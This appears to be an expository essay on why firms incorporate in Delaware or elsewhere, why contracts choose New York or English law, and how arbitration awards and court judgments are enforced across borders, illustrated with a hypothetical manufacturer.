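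Delaware also offers companies a legislature that fixes problems quickly, and the franchise tax gives it a reason to. Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, in *Is “DExit” real?*, put the tax at roughly 30% of the state's operating budget. The company statute is reviewed every year, according to Mondaq's *Three Years Of Delaware General Corporation Law Amendments*. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, proposed dropping its rule on shareholder proposals. By November 9 a council of Delaware lawyers had drafted a state law to replace it, according to Skadden's *Delaware Proposes Statutory Framework For Precatory Stockholder Proposals* (2026).

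Kahan and Kamar wrote in 2002 that no other state had copied Delaware's specialized court. Texas opened one in September 2024, and Hoggatt and colleagues count 192 cases and 42 written opinions in its first year. But the court's judges serve terms of only two years, and Nevada still needs voter approval for a permanent business court. A state also can't copy a century of decisions the way it can copy a statute in one legislative session. Texas has told its courts not to let other states' decisions override the plain meaning of its code, which limits how far they can rely on Delaware's decisions.

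### Good law, common use and the cost of leaving

Delaware's case law is partly a result of its popularity. More companies bring more disputes, which produce more precedent, and lawyers and investors everywhere learn the rules. This network effect would favor Delaware even if another state had a slightly better statute. Existing companies also face switching costs. To move, Calder's board would have to prepare a proposal, win a shareholder vote and perhaps defend a lawsuit over the move. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026), in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, argue that this lock-in, together with institutions that rivals cannot easily copy, keeps Delaware dominant.

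New companies help separate these explanations because they have no existing charter to give up. If only switching costs kept firms in Delaware, founders would incorporate elsewhere. Founders who still choose Delaware may do so for the quality of its law or because their investors' lawyers know it, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

The franchise tax gives a rough idea of how much better Delaware's law has to be to justify staying. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a Colorado company, pays Delaware $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650. *DExit for Dollars*, by Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars*, 2026), suggests treating the tax as something like a perpetuity, a payment that never ends. A perpetuity's present value is the annual payment divided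 by the discount rate, so at 8% Sonoma's saving would be worth about $2.5 million today. If Calder paid the same tax and its shares were worth $500 million, the saving would equal 0.5% of their value. Calder should then stay only if Delaware law adds more than the saving minus the cost of moving. It might also be able to cut the tax without leaving by authorizing fewer shares in its charter.

In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines studied 4,481 listed American companies between 1981 and 1996 using Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies scored up to about 5% higher than similar companies elsewhere and were more likely to receive takeover bids. A 5% gain in value would be worth $25 million to Calder, ten times the tax saving.

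Guhan Subramanian (2004) found in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* that the premium did not last. Small Delaware companies were worth more than small companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Neither study is conclusive, because companies choose where to incorporate and the better-run ones may have preferred Delaware. The premium could also have disappeared because other states improved their law until it was about as good as Delaware's, as Romano's account of defensive competition would predict.

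### The Musk ruling and the legislature's response

On January 30, 2024, in *Tornetta v. Musk*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, canceled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla's shareholders had approved for Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Delaware judges normally defer to a board's decision under the business judgment rule, but if a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, they may require the defendants to prove that the process and the price were fair. Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla, but McCormick held that his stake, his positions and his friendships with the directors who negotiated his pay gave him control over that transaction, and that the defendants had not proved it fair.

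Musk told his followers never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June. McCormick refused in December to let a second shareholder vote revive the package. A year later, on December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored it. According to Mayer Brown's *Reincorporation Considerations*, the justices held that cancellation was the wrong remedy and awarded $1 in nominal damages to the shareholder who had sued, but did not decide whether the pay was fair.

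Other companies had more practical worries. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery refused to enforce parts of an agreement that gave Ken Moelis a veto over many board decisions at Moelis & Company, the investment bank he founded. Many newly listed companies had similar agreements. According to Legal 500's *“DExit” in Review*, by lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, the legislature authorized such agreements in a bill that became law less than two months after it was introduced.

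Senate Bill 21, signed in March 2025, went further. Previously, a deal with a controlling shareholder got the benefit of the business judgment rule only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough for most deals, though a controlling shareholder who wants to buy out all the others still needs both. Under the bill, a shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and certain other powers, so Musk's 21.9% would have been too little.

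A shareholder in Clearway Energy challenged the new law, arguing that it unconstitutionally took cases away from the Court of Chancery and could not apply to claims that had already arisen. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026.

The legislature's changes have not stopped companies from leaving Delaware, and departures have not slowed so far. This suggests that the 2024 rulings were not the only reason companies left. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*, which tracks public companies worth at least $250 million, counts 33 that left between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, 12 of them in the first half of 2026. That half-year figure may exaggerate the pace, because shareholder meetings cluster in the spring and some of the 12 must have planned their moves before *Rutledge*.

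One reason is that the same judges apply the new statute, Senate Bill 21. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, were gradually losing voting control as they sold shares, and a committee of directors approved a plan to let them keep it. On October 16, 2026, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the plan. He agreed that the statute applied and that the directors were probably disinterested (Legal 500, *Delaware’s New Safe Harbor Statute*, 2026). But the statute also requires good faith, and he thought the committee had probably worked to justify the deal the founders wanted. The court has since cleared the way for an immediate appeal (Rutz, *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control*, 2026).

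In the opinion article *Delaware's federal court forced litigation funders into the open* (2026), Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian say that departing boards complain most often that they can no longer predict how the court will treat them. The article cites Virtu Financial, a trading firm that announced a move to Texas on November 4. Virtu also had a more specific grievance, because Laster had refused to dismiss a lawsuit against it. Companies commonly tell shareholders that they prefer detailed statutes to judicial interpretation, so they are objecting to the same judge-made law that Foley & Lardner counts as Delaware's great advantage.

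### Few departures and many new companies

Legal 500 counts 49 public companies that proposed leaving Delaware between January 1, 2024, and March 1, 2026. Shareholders approved 37 of the moves, 29 at meetings and eight by written consent, and had not yet voted on five. The other seven proposals had failed or been withdrawn. Forty of the 49 companies had a founder in charge, a dominant shareholder or a main business in a technology field such as cryptocurrency or cloud computing.

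New incorporations in Delaware rose sharply over much of the same period. In *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, Verstein used a database of about 100 million business formations and found about 30% more new Delaware corporations in 2025 than in 2024. Delaware had averaged 1,090 new corporations a week from 2020 to 2024, and that average rose by 309. Formations in the rest of the country did not rise significantly. His data stop in October 2025, but the annual report's full-year figures imply a 28% increase, from about 58,000 corporations to 75,000.

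The two trends are compatible because they mostly involve different kinds of company. A founder who controls a listed technology company has good reason to care how judges treat controlling shareholders. Two engineers starting a private company don't have public shareholders who might sue them, and they may want the charter that investors' lawyers already know. Departures are also far less common than new incorporations, with 37 approved in 26 months against 75,000 new corporations in one year. Verstein estimates that private companies pay about two thirds of Delaware's chartering revenue.

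He does not credit Senate Bill 21 with the increase. New incorporations began to rise before the bill appeared and well after the 2024 amendments passed, and he mentions the change of president as another possible cause. New companies have no switching costs, so the increase shows that something else also keeps Delaware popular.

Figures for new stock market listings, or initial public offerings (IPOs), seem to conflict even more. *DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey showing that Delaware's share fell from over 80% in 2022–2024 to just under 62% in 2025. The Delaware Division of Corporations claims nearly 70% for the same year. *IPOs* (2026), a later post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, cites a count by Edwards in which the Cayman Islands ranked first in early 2026, with 109 of 200 listings. Much of the disagreement arises because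 the counts include different companies.

| Count | Period | Listings included | Delaware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houlihan Lokey, in *DExit* | 2025 | IPOs, no size limit given | just under 62% |
| Delaware Division of Corporations | 2025 | US-based IPOs | nearly 70% |
| Analysis Group | 2025 | US-incorporated, over $250 million, no SPACs | 77% |
| Analysis Group | first half of 2026 | same as above | 87% |
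| Edwards, in *IPOs* | first half of 2026 | all 200 IPOs, including 112 SPACs | 28.5% |

A SPAC is a shell company that raises money from the public and then looks for a business to buy. SPACs account for most of the Cayman total, and Delaware ranks first without them. The gap between 62% and 77% in 2025 probably reflects smaller companies, some of which went to Nevada to save on fees. Nevada had nearly 17% of listings in the Houlihan Lokey data and Texas just under 4%. Among larger companies, Delaware's share recovered in early 2026, but it was only 7% by market value because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, listed as a Texas corporation worth $1.77 trillion.

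### Who votes to leave

Dell Technologies, the computer maker, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in June 2026. Revell (2026), in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*, reports 97% approval. The vote is weaker evidence about Delaware law than that figure suggests, because Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to pass the proposal by themselves (A&O Shearman, *Beyond DExit*, 2026).

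Exxon Mobil is better evidence of what ordinary investors will accept, because no single shareholder controls it. In May its investors voted to move its legal home to Texas, although the two leading firms that advise investors on votes opposed the move. The preliminary count was 71.3% in favor, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*. But Exxon was leaving New Jersey, not Delaware. It had kept its New Jersey charter for 37 years after moving its headquarters to Texas in 1989, and it did not complain about New Jersey's law when it left, so the delay looks a lot like habit.

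Other companies had less success with shareholders. Texas Capital Bancshares, a bank, failed to win approval in April, and a proposal to leave Delaware won only 31% support at Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker. Shareholders have some reason to hesitate. ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race* notes that Nevada law makes it harder for them to remove directors and takes away their vote on changes to the number of authorized shares. Texas lets a company bar shareholders with less than 3% of its stock from suing on its behalf. A federal court has already used such a bylaw to dismiss a case that the owner of 100 Southwest Airlines shares brought over the end of free checked bags. Such rules may save a company from expensive and pointless lawsuits, or protect managers who deserve to be sued. The argument between Cary and Winter therefore applies to these moves too, and it is too early to settle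 it using share prices.

Firms kept leaving Delaware through the year. In July, four energy businesses with a combined equity value of about $89 billion announced moves to Texas, though all four were partnerships or limited liability companies, not corporations. Texas Pacific Land (2026) changed its charter on November 17 after 89.4% of the votes cast favored the move. The company, which owns land, began in 1888 as a business trust and says its only meaningful connection to Delaware was its incorporation there. A company that operates in Texas owes the Texas franchise tax wherever it is chartered, so a Delaware charter means paying a second franchise tax. Even so, one of the lawyers Anderson interviewed said many of her clients felt no strong need to move, given the work involved.

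### Where the leavers went

Almost all the companies that left Delaware moved to another American state. Of the 12 larger companies that left in the first half of 2026, seven chose Texas and five chose Nevada. Simon Property Group, a shopping mall owner, moved to Indiana in 2025. In a review written before the *Rutledge* decision, Mayer Brown counted about 60 public companies that had changed their place of incorporation since January 2024. About half had left Delaware, mostly for Nevada, and at least one had gone to the Cayman Islands.

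About 18 of the 60 companies (30%) moved to Delaware. Around seven came from abroad, including from the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. Roughly two of those seven were SPACs that changed their charters as they merged with the businesses they were buying. Five other companies came from Nevada. Analysis Group finds only five arrivals over a longer period, but it excludes companies worth less than $250 million.

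None of these companies tried to do without a charter. When a company moves from Delaware to Texas, a different statute and different judges govern disputes among its shareholders and directors. Its bank can still sue it in New York, and courts in other states recognize its Texas charter as they did its Delaware one. When Texas Pacific Land moved, its shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange without a break, and its shareholders did not have to do anything.

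Delaware law itself made it easier for companies to leave. In *Maffei v. Palkon*, in February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should normally defer to a board that decides to move. In 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed three lawsuits because a Tesla bylaw required shareholders to bring such cases in Texas, even though the suits were filed before Tesla moved there and adopted the bylaw. So companies can move to another state with little disruption when the old state lets them leave, the new one will accept them and other states' courts recognize the change. An AI operation that reputable states refused to register could not count on any of these conditions.

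## Why contracts choose New York or English law

Many large contracts name New York or English law even when neither party does business there, though firms could easily choose another law. Calder needs a shareholder vote and a new filing to move its charter from Delaware to Texas, but it only has to change a sentence to put its next contract under a different law.

### How outsiders get New York or English law

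American courts traditionally required some connection between a contract and the law it named. New York's legislature dropped that requirement in 1984 for transactions of at least $250,000, but the New York General Obligations Law excludes contracts for labor and for personal or household services. Parties to smaller deals can still choose New York law, but a judge may then ask how the deal is connected to New York.

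In *IRB-Brasil Resseguros v. Inepar Investments* (2012), a Brazilian reinsurer had bought notes that a Brazilian company guaranteed. The guarantor argued that its guarantee was void under Brazilian law because its board had never approved it. New York's highest court applied New York law and enforced the guarantee. The court held that the statute makes the usual weighing of competing laws unnecessary, as Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *When You Choose New York Law* explains. Judges have also read the statute's exceptions narrowly. In the case where a federal court applied New York law against Louisiana's policy, owners of property worth roughly $22 million argued that the statute did not cover insurance. The court disagreed because nothing in the text excludes insurance, according to Transnational Litigation Blog.

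New York ordinarily limits lawsuits between two out-of-state companies. The New York General Obligations Law lifts those limits for contracts that meet its $1 million threshold, even if the defendant is a foreign state. New York's procedural rules also bar judges from dismissing such a case because another country would be a more convenient place to sue.

Foreign companies with a contract worth between $250,000 and $1 million can choose New York law but may be unable to sue in New York. Suppose the Korean foundry signs a $600,000 contract with a Brazilian mining company that specifies New York law and New York courts. The choice of law is valid, but the state courts may lack the power to hear the case, whatever the two companies agreed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Small Potatoes Problem with New York Forum Selection Clauses*. A federal court probably could not hear it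 either, because federal jurisdiction over ordinary contract disputes usually requires an American on at least one side.

England reached a similar position through its judges. In *Vita Food Products v. Unus Shipping* (1939), a Nova Scotian ship had carried herring from Newfoundland under documents that chose English law. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from much of the British Empire, held that parties could choose English law for a contract with no connection to England, as long as the choice was honest and lawful.

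England's rule on choice of law now comes from the Rome I Regulation, an EU law that Britain kept when it left the Union, and it sets no minimum contract value. But if everything else about a contract is in one other country, that country's mandatory rules still apply. Consumers and employees also keep certain protections. A clause naming the English courts lets a claimant send court papers abroad without a judge's permission. TheCityUK, an industry body, expected in *Legal excellence, internationally renowned* (2019) that EU courts would go on upholding choices of English law after Brexit, because they still apply Rome I.

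### What American filings show

*The Flight to New York* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2009) studied 2,882 contracts that companies attached to Form 8-K, a filing that reports important events to the SEC. The contracts came from six months of 2002, or seven months for mergers. New York law governed 46% of them, and Delaware law came next with 15%. New York law dominated financing contracts and was the most common choice in most other types. Parties rarely chose Delaware law except for mergers and for contracts that set up Delaware business trusts.

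Only 39% of the contracts named a court for lawsuits. Of those, 41% chose New York and 11% chose Delaware, so only about 16% of all the contracts named New York's courts, although New York law governed nearly half. Some of the contracts that named no court may have had arbitration clauses, and parties to the rest could still sue in any court that had power over the defendant. Many companies apparently valued New York's rules even without a promise that a New York judge would apply them, which is some evidence that a chosen law is useful apart from a particular court. But these companies could all expect to find a court somewhere.

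In *Choice of Law*, Sanga (2013) studied nearly a million contracts that companies disclosed to the SEC between 1996 and 2012. He compared each state's share of the governing-law clauses with its share of contracting activity. Firms chose only New York and Delaware law more often than those states' contracting activity would predict, and Delaware was an extreme outlier. Over the period, firms moved toward the laws of Delaware, New York and Nevada. Sanga suggests that companies chartered in Delaware or Nevada carry that state's law over into their contracts, while New York benefits from network effects.

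These filings are a poor guide to world trade. Form 8-K is mainly for American listed companies, which attach only contracts that matter to investors. If Calder were listed, it would probably file its $40 million loan agreement but not its order for castings. A Turkish mill and a Kenyan importer that trade with each other file nothing. Many American companies borrow from New York banks, so the lenders' location may explain part of New York's share.

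### The 40% figure for English law

No public register records which law private contracts name. The most quoted estimate is that English law governs around 40% of international business and financial transactions. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, gives this figure in *The UK raises the bar in global justice*. The law firm Wedlake Bell's *Making a good deal better* (2025) notes that the Law Society was quoting other research. Portland's *Commercial Courts Report 2025* also gives the figure. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, applied "around two fifths" to both cross-border transactions and corporate arbitrations in his March 2026 speech, *Harnessing English Law for Economic Growth*.

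The number probably comes from a survey that counted respondents rather than contracts. Queen Mary University of London's *Global survey reveals corporate choices in international arbitration* (2010) reports that 40% of respondents used English law most often and 17% New York law. There were 136 questionnaires, so 40% means about 54 corporate lawyers if everyone answered. A company that used English law for 30% of its contracts, and no other law for more than 20%, would count in full toward the 40%.

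The Economist repeated the survey result fairly accurately in 2014, according to Queen Mary University of London's *School of Law research referenced in The Economist*. By 2019 TheCityUK was reporting that English law was used in "40% of all global corporate arbitrations". The Law Society's *Global legal centre* credits the same claim to a report by Oxera, an economics consultancy, and a Ministry of Justice brochure gives it as an estimate for 2019. The 2025 publications have "transactions" in place of "arbitrations". The 2010 survey is the most likely origin because the number and subject match, though TheCityUK may have had another source.

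The share of cases governed by each law varies widely between arbitration institutions. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Law as the Gold Standard Choice* (2019) cites a study by Gilles Cuniberti of disputes before the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in 2007–12. English law governed 11% of the contracts, Swiss law 10% and the laws of American states 4%. The association objects, reasonably, that an institution based in Europe will handle fewer New York contracts. Location also skews the figures from London's own institution, where English law naturally does well.

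More recent figures for other kinds of business come from Hook Tangaza's *Harnessing English law for economic growth* (2026), which Goldsmith, a Law Society council member, summarizes.

| Measure | English law's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| New ICC arbitrations, 2024 | 15% | Law Society |
| Singapore International Arbitration Centre cases, 2024 | 27.4% | Law Society |
| London Court of International Arbitration cases, 2024 | 78% | Law Society |
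| International seaborne trade | 50% | Goldsmith |
| Global agricultural trade | 28% | Goldsmith |
| Global insurance premiums, 2025 | 7% | Goldsmith |

Most of these sources have an interest in promoting English law. The Law Society's *Global position of English law in 2025* (2025) tells solicitors to use its figures to "help you win prospective clients". Britain's justice ministry commissioned the Hook Tangaza report but describes it as independent. Large law firms paid for the Oxera report, which was produced for LegalUK, a lobbying group according to the Global Legal Post's *‘An underappreciated asset’*. Before that report, LegalUK's side admitted in Prospect's *What is English law worth* that nobody knew how much English law earned the country. Lammy's figure of £250 billion for mergers under English law is also old, dating from 2019 according to Travers Smith's *New report commissioned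 by LegalUK reveals the significant economic value*.

The case counts are more reliable than the 40% figure because each institution can count its own cases, but they cover only contracts that led to disputes. Portland, a communications firm with a litigation practice, counted 1,368 litigants in the London Commercial Court's judgments for 2024–25, of whom 61.7% came from outside the UK. These figures show that foreigners use the court heavily, but not how many contracts choose English law.

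### Strictness, neutrality and habit

Miller (2010), in *Bargains Bicoastal*, attributes New York's lead to its strict contract law. New York's courts enforce a bargain as written and rarely rewrite it, while California's are more willing to adjust a contract for reasons of fairness or public policy. Large companies choose a law before they know what disputes will arise, so Miller takes their preference for New York as evidence that strict rules work better for commercial contracts.

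In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the tenant of a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance its lease required. New York's highest court refused to excuse the tenant, because the parties could have dealt with that risk in the lease. If a contract's wording is clear, New York judges also generally ignore other evidence of what the parties meant. California's highest court, by contrast, held in 1968 that a judge may consider such evidence even when the wording looks clear.

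New York's strict approach appeals to Calder's bank. If the loan agreement treats a late financial report as a default, the bank wants to know that a judge won't excuse the delay out of sympathy. Calder may benefit too, through a lower interest rate. But New York also has the banks and law firms that write these agreements, so its lead over California doesn't prove that parties choose its law because it is strict.

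For *Context Matters*, Kostritsky (2015) interviewed 15 merger lawyers and sent a survey to all 812 who had worked on 343 merger agreements from the first half of 2011. The 109 who replied gave many reasons for choosing a law, and these varied with the deal. Strictness was not the main reason, and most of the lawyers did not simply copy the last contract. Of those who answered, 99 of 103 had chosen Delaware law at least once, and 66 of 104 had chosen New York law.

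Clients usually had little say. Sixty-four of 100 respondents put the client's part in the decision at 20% or less. Most respondents also thought the choice of court influenced the choice of law. One lawyer said she never paired one state's law with another state's courts, because she feared an Ohio judge would put an Ohio "spin" on Delaware law. Another said that deal lawyers dislike California law because of its hostility to non-compete agreements and Louisiana law because of its civil code.

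Kostritsky's results don't settle why lenders prefer New York law, because only 13.4% of the lawyers replied and Delaware law is unusually popular for mergers. But they weaken Miller's inference, because a clause that a law firm picked is poor evidence of what its client wanted.

Unlike two American merger partners, the parties to an international contract may each want to avoid the other's home law. Calder doesn't want Korean law, and the foundry doesn't want Massachusetts law. White & Case's summary of the 2010 Queen Mary survey, *International Arbitration Survey* (2010), lists the perceived neutrality of a legal system as the top reason for choosing its law, with a weighted score of 66%. Suitability for the type of contract scored 60% and familiarity 58%.

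Familiarity might explain why Calder and the foundry chose English law over Swiss law, which would be just as neutral between them. Companies that could not get their own law often looked for something similar. The survey gives the example of Turkish companies choosing Swiss law, on which Turkey modeled its own. Some interviewees called the dispute clause the "2am clause", because negotiators reached it only after settling the commercial terms.

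Parties often don't choose the governing law themselves. Goldsmith notes that many standard contracts already specify English law, and that financiers strongly influence the choice. A grain trader who uses a trade association's printed form may get English law along with the delivery terms. To replace it, the trader would have to explain the change to a bank and an insurer that already know the form.

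Lawyers can revise standard wording quickly when they work together. A 2021 post on the University of Oxford's law blog found that after calls for change in 2009, lawyers updated governing-law clauses much faster in English-law contracts than in New York-law contracts. The post suggests that English firms may coordinate their drafting better, but calls for more research.

States also work to keep this business. *The Market for Contracts* (Miller and Eisenberg, 2009) describes New York as competing for contracts much as Delaware competes for corporate charters. Britain has a panel to promote English law. The Law Society puts Britain's exports of legal services at £9.02 billion in 2024. Most of that money goes to lawyers, whereas Delaware's franchise tax goes to the state.

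Strictness probably matters most in lending, where the bank has already paid out its money and mainly wants it back. In commodity trades, printed forms and familiarity probably matter more. Firms would stop using New York or English law, despite all these reasons for choosing it, if judges stopped applying it reliably.

### When the debtor's own state changes the debt

Governments sometimes want to change contracts that they or their companies have signed. In early 2012 Greece could not repay its bonds. It asked private investors to exchange each €100 of bonds for €31.50 of new bonds and €15 of short-term notes from the eurozone's rescue fund, a loss of 53.5% of face value.

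About €177 billion of the bonds were under Greek law, and most had no clause that let a majority bind the other holders. On February 23, Greece's parliament passed Law 4050/2012, which retroactively added such a rule. The exchange would bind every holder if holders of at least half of the Greek-law debt voted and those with two thirds of the voting amount agreed. Holders of about 86% of the debt accepted, and the law forced the exchange on the rest.

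The Greek parliament could not do this to the bonds governed by English law, because an English court would apply English law to decide what they promised, and a Greek statute could not change that. In *Adams v. National Bank of Greece and Athens* (1961), the House of Lords had already refused to apply a Greek statute meant to release a bank from its guarantee of sterling bonds.

Greece had to rely on the voting clauses already in its foreign-law bonds, and these clauses generally applied to one bond issue at a time. Some investors held enough of a single issue to block the vote. About €6.4 billion of foreign-law bonds, mostly under English law, stayed out of the exchange, and Greece paid them in full, starting with about €435 million that May. Investors who accepted the exchange received new bonds under English law, which gave them the same protection against another Greek statute.

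English courts also protect creditors when a foreign insolvency would cancel a debt governed by English law. In *Antony Gibbs & Sons v. La Société Industrielle et Commerciale des Métaux* (1890), English merchants had sold copper to a French company that refused to accept it and then went into liquidation in France. The company argued that the French proceedings had discharged the merchants' claim, but the Court of Appeal held that French law could not discharge a debt under an English contract. Under this rule, known as the Gibbs rule, a foreign insolvency discharges an English-law debt only if the creditor accepts the result or takes part in the proceedings.

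The International Bank of Azerbaijan tried to get around the Gibbs rule after it restructured about $3.3 billion of debt at home in 2017. Most creditors supported the plan, but Sberbank, a Russian bank that had lent it $20 million under English law, did not take part. The Azerbaijani bank's representative asked an English court to indefinitely block Sberbank and another creditor from suing. In 2018 the Court of Appeal refused, because such a ban would in practice have taken away the rights the rule protected. Insolvency lawyers often criticize the rule, partly because English courts are willing to alter debts governed by foreign law in their own restructurings.

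A creditor whose debt survives in England under the Gibbs rule can still collect only where the debtor has assets and the local court recognizes the debt. Suppose Sberbank had won a $20 million judgment in London and the Azerbaijani bank had no assets in England. A court in Azerbaijan would apply the restructuring and treat the loan as discharged. A New York court might do the same, even though the debt would still be owed in England. In 2018 a New York bankruptcy judge gave effect to a Croatian plan for Agrokor, a food and retail group, even though it altered English-law debts.

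Greece paid the investors who held out even though state immunity would have made most of its property very hard to seize. They held only about 3% of the bonds in the exchange, and a default could have brought years of lawsuits while Greece was trying to regain access to lenders. A debtor that doesn't need future lenders has much less reason to pay. If an AI operation were such a debtor and could also keep its assets out of every court's reach, a supplier that sold it steel on credit under English law would have little chance of collecting.

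## Whether arbitration frees firms from national courts

A creditor who wins in one country's courts may be unable to collect if the debtor's assets are in another, as Sberbank would have been in Azerbaijan. Arbitration partly solves this problem because the arbitrators don't work for either party's state and most countries have promised to enforce their awards. But if the foundry won't pay Calder willingly, the value of an award still depends on which courts will help enforce it.

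### From the clause to the money

Calder's contract with the Korean foundry requires disputes to be arbitrated in London. When the castings crack, the foundry might ignore the clause and sue in South Korea for the unpaid price. Under the *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, the Korean court must refer the companies to arbitration if Calder asks, unless it finds the arbitration agreement void, inoperative or impossible to perform. So a state court may have to act before the tribunal exists.

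The foundry could also refuse to choose an arbitrator. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, an English court can then make the appointment. The court can remove an arbitrator if there are justifiable doubts about his impartiality, and freeze assets that the foundry might move before the tribunal rules. The arbitrators hear the evidence and decide who owes what, and judges mostly stay out of that stage.

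The tribunal awards Calder $3 million. The foundry has 28 days to challenge the award in the English courts, where it can argue that the tribunal had no jurisdiction or that a serious irregularity caused it substantial injustice. It may also appeal on a point of English law with the court's permission, unless the parties agreed to exclude such appeals. If an English judge sets the award aside, Calder may have no award to enforce.

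If the award stands and the foundry still doesn't pay, Calder takes its certified copies to a Korean court. South Korea applies the New York Convention only to awards that were made in another member state and concern commercial disputes, according to *Contracting States*, a list of the treaty's members. A London award about castings meets both conditions.

The Korean court does not hear the case again. Article V of the New York Convention allows it to refuse enforcement only on certain grounds, and the foundry has to prove most of them. Besides incapacity and lack of notice, it could prove any of the following:

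- The arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The tribunal decided something that the parties had not submitted to it.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure broke the parties' agreement.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside or suspended it.

The Korean court can also refuse on its own initiative if Korean law does not allow arbitration of this kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate Korea's public policy. Public policy is probably the hardest ground to predict, because each country's judges decide what it covers.

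An ordinary mistake is not on the list of grounds for refusing enforcement. If the arbitrators misread the Sale of Goods Act and awarded Calder twice what it had lost, the Korean court should still enforce the award. Even if the foundry proves one of the grounds, the court may still enforce the award. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, describes the New York Convention as a "ceiling" on national courts' control over awards, so a state may enforce them more readily than the treaty requires.

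The foundry can also try to delay enforcement. If it has challenged the award in London, the Korean court may wait for the result. Calder can ask the court to make the foundry provide security in the meantime, so that the money is still there afterwards.

Once the Korean court accepts the award, Calder needs its help again to seize the foundry's property, under procedures that the New York Convention leaves to local law. Arbitrators decide the merits of the dispute, but national courts keep the power to enforce the award. Calder may never need a judge if the foundry cooperates, but resistance at every stage would involve judges in two countries.

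### The route for court judgments

Suppose the castings contract had named the London courts instead, and an English judge had ordered the foundry to pay the $3 million. The New York Convention covers only arbitration awards, so Calder would need a treaty on judgments. The International Trade Centre's *Convention of 30 June 2005 on the Choice of Court Agreements* calls the 2005 Hague Convention the litigation counterpart of the New York Convention. The 2005 treaty generally requires courts in member states to enforce a judgment from the court the parties chose. But it applies only to exclusive clauses, which send all disputes to one court or one country's courts, and it excludes consumer and employment contracts.

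Many banks prefer an asymmetric clause, which ties the borrower to one court but lets the bank sue elsewhere. A second treaty, the 2019 Hague Convention, covers judgments under asymmetric and non-exclusive clauses, and many judgments where the contract named no court, according to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025). The treaty excludes insolvency, defamation and intellectual property, and applies only if the lawsuit began after it was in force in both countries, according to Stephens Scown, an English law firm.

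The larger difference is in membership. *Contracting States* lists 172 parties to the New York Convention. States that had not joined as of September 2026 included Libya, Namibia, North Korea and Somalia, according to UNCITRAL (2026). By contrast, the 2005 Hague Convention binds 38 states and the European Union, according to Conflict of Laws' *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026). The United States signed it in 2009 and China in 2017, but neither has ratified it, according to *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements* (2025) by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which sponsors both Hague treaties. HCCH's list for the 2019 convention has 32 states and the European Union, and Uruguay is the only one outside Europe (HCCH counts Andorra from June 2026).

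| | New York Convention | Hague 2005 | Hague 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other courts enforce | arbitral awards | judgments from a court named in an exclusive clause | many other civil and commercial judgments |
| Members | 172 | 38 states and the EU | 32 states and the EU |
| United Kingdom | member | member | member |
| United States | member | signed only | signed only |
| China | member | signed only | not signed |
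| South Korea | member | not signed | not signed |
| Russia | member | not signed | signed only |

Neither Hague treaty would help Calder in South Korea, where local rules on foreign judgments would decide whether the English judgment could be enforced. The same goes for a New York judgment that Calder's bank wanted to enforce in Germany, because the United States is not bound by either treaty. A firm that arbitrates can therefore ask courts for help in far more countries than a firm with a court judgment. This is a good reason to arbitrate, but the firm still depends on those courts.

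### How often contracts choose arbitration

If firms mainly wanted to escape national courts, most international contracts would have an arbitration clause. Published estimates of the share that have one range from 15% to 90%. Surveys tend to produce high figures. In one regular survey, about 90% of respondents prefer arbitration to other ways of settling disputes, but this measures their preferences rather than how many contracts contain the clause, and lawyers who specialize in arbitration are probably the most likely to answer.

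Nyarko (2018), in *We'll See You in . . . Court!*, collected 507,852 contracts that 18,641 companies had filed with the SEC between 2000 and 2016, and trained a program to recognize clauses about disputes. About a tenth of the contracts were international. Of these, 25% had an arbitration clause and 34% had a clause choosing a court. Of the international contracts that chose a court, 45% chose New York's. Arbitration clauses became slightly less common over the period.

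*An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Clauses in International Supply Contracts* (Coyle) covers 157 contracts filed between 2011 and 2015. Of these, 55% had an arbitration clause and 36% had a clause choosing a court.

Both studies used contracts that companies had judged important enough to file with the SEC, and nearly all of these contracts involved an American party, so the gap can't come from comparing American filings with world trade. Nyarko's program probably isn't the cause either. When he tested it on paragraphs that people had already classified, it found 94% of the clauses, and 89% of the clauses it flagged were real.

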